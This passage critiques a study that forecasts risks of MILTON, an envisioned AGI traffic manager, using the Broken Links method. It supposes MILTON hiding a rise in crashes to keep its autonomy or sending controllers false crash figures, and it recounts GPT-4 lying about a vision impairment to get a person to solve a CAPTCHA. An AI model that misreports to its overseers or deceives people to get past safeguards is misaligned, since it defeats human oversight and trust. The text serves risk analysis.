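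Broken Links deals with information that fails to arrive. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that MILTON might withhold information on purpose, for instance by hiding a rise in crashes to avoid losing some of its autonomy. But MILTON could also send its controllers a false crash figure. The link would then appear to work, so the controllers would have less reason to investigate than if they had received nothing.

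The paper's example from a real system is GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. It got a person to help it pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to be a human with a vision impairment. This doesn't count as missing information under the method, because the person asked and received an answer, even though the answer was a lie.

An analyst could extend the method by checking each link again, this time supposing that the information arrives but is wrong. This would also help identify the risks of cyber-attacks, in which an outsider might feed MILTON false reports of traffic jams. The paper left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet and recommended separate research on cybersecurity.

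### Who checked the forecasts

Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that members of the team developed EAST and Broken Links and understand them deeply, that the team has long experience in road safety research, and that there were no experts to consult because no one was building an AGI to manage road transport.

The first two replies are good reasons to think the team applied the method properly. They don't show that another team would find the same risks, and the same eight people wrote the full accounts of both the drone and MILTON. The third reply is weaker because, although there were no experts on AGI traffic managers, many traffic engineers, police officers and AI researchers could have said whether the links looked realistic and what was missing. Carden's doctoral research used interviews and a workshop with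 people from the outdoor sector in a similar way.

The authors also accept that imagining a future system limits the study, and reply that they had no alternative because AGI did not exist. That is a fair defence of using an envisioned world, but researchers could still try Broken Links on an AI traffic system already in use, with one group forecasting its failures and another recording what later goes wrong. This would show whether the method can predict anything about AI on real roads, though a good result wouldn't prove the forecasts about MILTON.
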